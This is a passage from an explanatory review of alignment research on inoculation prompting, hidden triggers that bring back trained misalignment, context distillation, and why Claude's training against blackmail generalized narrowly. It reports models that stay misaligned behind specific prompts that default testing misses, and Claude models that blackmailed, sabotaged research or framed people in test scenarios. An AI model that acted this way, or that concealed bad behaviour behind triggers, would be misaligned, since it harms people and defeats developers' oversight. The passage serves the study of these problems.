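Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts bring back the trained behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5 models with an inoculation prompt on five sets of bad advice, on subjects such as medicine and extreme sports. The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

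For each test prompt $t$, they measured how closely the model's activations resembled those from training:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

Here $h(q,t)$ is the set of activations just before the model answers question $q$, $\mu$ is the average of the same activations over the inoculated training examples, and $Q$ is a set of questions kept apart from the behaviour test. For comparison, a separate program measured how close each test prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt. They also ran the whole procedure on models inoculated against capitals. The table shows how well each measure predicted the return of the behaviour, as a rank correlation:

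| Behaviour and model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did so badly on capitals because some test prompts told the model not to use them. Those prompts are worded much like the inoculation prompt but have the opposite effect.

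The correlations for misalignment are harder to interpret. A prompt such as "You give bad advice" would make many models behave worse even without inoculation, and would move their activations closer to those for "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Kwon and colleagues correlated similarity with the total rate of misalignment, not with the increase over the original model, so ordinary instruction-following may account for part of the result. They also note that the evidence is correlational. Changing the activations directly, without changing the prompt, would be a stronger test.

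Other ways of suppressing misalignment can also hide it. Kwon and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed harmless examples into the training data or trained the model on harmless examples afterwards. Both methods improved results on standard tests, but cues from the original training could still bring the bad behaviour back. A developer who tests only with the default system prompt would miss this.

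### The flamingo experiment

Surprise may not be the whole explanation either, because a prompt that contains no instruction can sometimes have much the same effect. In a small experiment, a researcher trained a Qwen model on harmful medical advice under several system prompts. One was an instruction to give bad medical advice, as in ordinary inoculation. Another was just "MEDICAL QUERY", and a third was just "FLAMINGO BURRITO".

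Training with either of the two odd prompts prevented general misalignment under Qwen's default system prompt almost as well as training with the real inoculation prompt, even though "FLAMINGO BURRITO" can't have made bad medical advice less surprising. But when the researcher put the odd prompts back, the models trained with them were as misaligned as one trained in the ordinary way. They also gave bad medical advice with or without the prompt. The model trained with the real inoculation prompt showed no significant misalignment in any of these conditions.

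In the researcher's explanation, a model learns "behave badly" more easily than "behave badly when asked about medicine". An unusual string gives the model an easy feature to attach the bad behaviour to, so the general rule is no longer easier to learn. In the goblin equation, a distinctive prompt would make it easier for training to raise $n$ than $b$. That would not explain why medical questions remained a second trigger, for which the researcher had no firm explanation.

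By contrast, when Tan and colleagues put a meaningless trigger string in front of insecure code examples for GPT-4.1, it did not prevent general misalignment. A prompt that closely matched their successful one but didn't mention the errors in the code also failed. The two experiments used different models and data, and the flamingo experiment had only one training run per prompt, so it is too early to say that any odd string will work. Even if one does, the model still behaves badly whenever the string appears.

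### Where inoculation fails

An inoculation prompt has to bring out the unwanted trait before training starts, but some traits don't respond to prompts. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. In one, a model with safety training refused to produce hate speech when asked. In another, a model without assistant training followed system prompts too unreliably to flatter users on request.

The third was a cipher the model did not know. It shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The training answers were in enciphered French, and the aim was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation failed to suppress the unwanted trait in all three tests, as expected if the surprise explanation is right.

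Their alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They first train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then keep it attached and unchanged while a second adapter learns the main task, and finally discard the first. The method worked in all three tests. Models learned to write ordinary French, although the training data contained no unenciphered French words. Across nine tests, the adapters tended to give better trade-offs than inoculation prompts, but the uncertainty was large. The version that left the fewest hidden triggers also lost more of the wanted traits.

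Inoculation prompts can also affect traits the developer wants. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted behaviour depend on features of the prompt. A developer might teach a model a useful skill under an inoculation prompt and then find that the skill is weaker without the prompt. The paper proposes using the prompt on only part of the data and including a clean set of examples that show the wanted behaviour under ordinary prompts. The Nerdy training lacked such examples.

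In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour may also lead the model to try more of it. Riché and colleagues list this risk among the method's known drawbacks.

### Training a prompt's effect into the model

Sometimes a developer wants the effect of a prompt to persist without it. A long system prompt takes up space in every conversation and may lose its hold as the conversation grows. In context distillation, the model writes answers with the prompt $s$ in its input, and the developer then removes the prompt and trains the model to give the same answers without it. The aim is to minimize

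$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid s, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

over many questions $x$. This quantity measures how far the trained model's answers without the prompt, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, are from the original model's answers with it, $p_0(y \mid s, x)$. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Context distillation and inoculation use the prompt at opposite stages:

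| Method | Prompt present when the answers are written | Prompt present during training on them | Behaviour without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Yes | No | Stronger |
| Inoculation | No | Yes | Weaker than after ordinary training |
| Nerdy reward | Yes | Yes | Stronger, according to OpenAI's inference |

If OpenAI reused Nerdy answers without their system prompt, it carried out context distillation on the goblins by accident.

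Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used the procedure deliberately to improve Claude's behaviour in fictional ethical dilemmas. They added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote training answers, then deleted the instructions before training on those answers. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, respect established rules and oppose deception. Answers written with these instructions contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and the model trained on them kept more of the good behaviour than one trained on answers written without the instructions.

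Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misbehaviour further, but give no figure. The surprise explanation fits this result too, because a ruthless prompt makes good behaviour less likely, so each well-behaved answer changes the parameters more.

### Training that stays too narrow

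Goblins spread further than anyone wanted. Good behaviour often does not spread far enough, and Claude's training against blackmail is an example. In the tests, Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three tests:

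| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with the best temporary instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations much like the test, had little effect on its own. Training on better-reasoned answers helped much more, but the improvement was partly limited to the test. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

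Training on the advice data carried over better. In those conversations, a user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through, so Claude has no tools to misuse and no shutdown to prevent. Sonnet 4 trained on this data nevertheless did as well on the blackmail tests as when it was trained on 28 times as much data from scenarios similar to the tests, and it had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audit.

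The comparison changed both the type of scenario and the quality of the answers, so it doesn't establish that training data should be unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude review each piece of advice against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and rewrite it. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The comparison doesn't show how well the similar scenarios would have done with the same rewriting.

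Claude's good behaviour also depended on details that should not matter. In one test, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in fiction. To change how the model expects AIs to behave, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

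The narrowness probably came in part from the training prompts. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were chats without tools, and the good behaviour learned from them did not fully carry over to agents with tools. In later training, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats brought a small but significant improvement on the blackmail tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. If the text around a behaviour varies, training is less likely to tie the behaviour to any one part of that text.

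That cannot be the full explanation, since every rewarded goblin also appeared under a single prompt and the habit still spread. Perhaps it spread because a metaphor fits into almost any answer, whereas a strong goal in the prompt and everything the model has learned from fiction can work against a refusal to blackmail. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which trained behaviours will spread. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic now puts more of its effort into tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours, as OpenAI had to do with the goblins.
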